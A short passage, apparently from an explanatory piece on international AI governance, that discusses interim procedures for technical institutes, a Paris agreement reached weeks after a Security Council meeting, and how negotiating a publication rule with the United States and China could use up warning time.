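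Interim moves are meant to close that gap by letting technical institutes start the process and requiring members to object if they want to stop it. Governments can also act faster than their reputation suggests. The Paris signatories agreed on a text less than seven weeks after the Security Council meeting, though without risk limits and without the United States or China. Shared test formats could advance that quickly without those two countries, but a publication rule would need both, and the months they spent negotiating it would use up some of the warning time the rule was meant to use.
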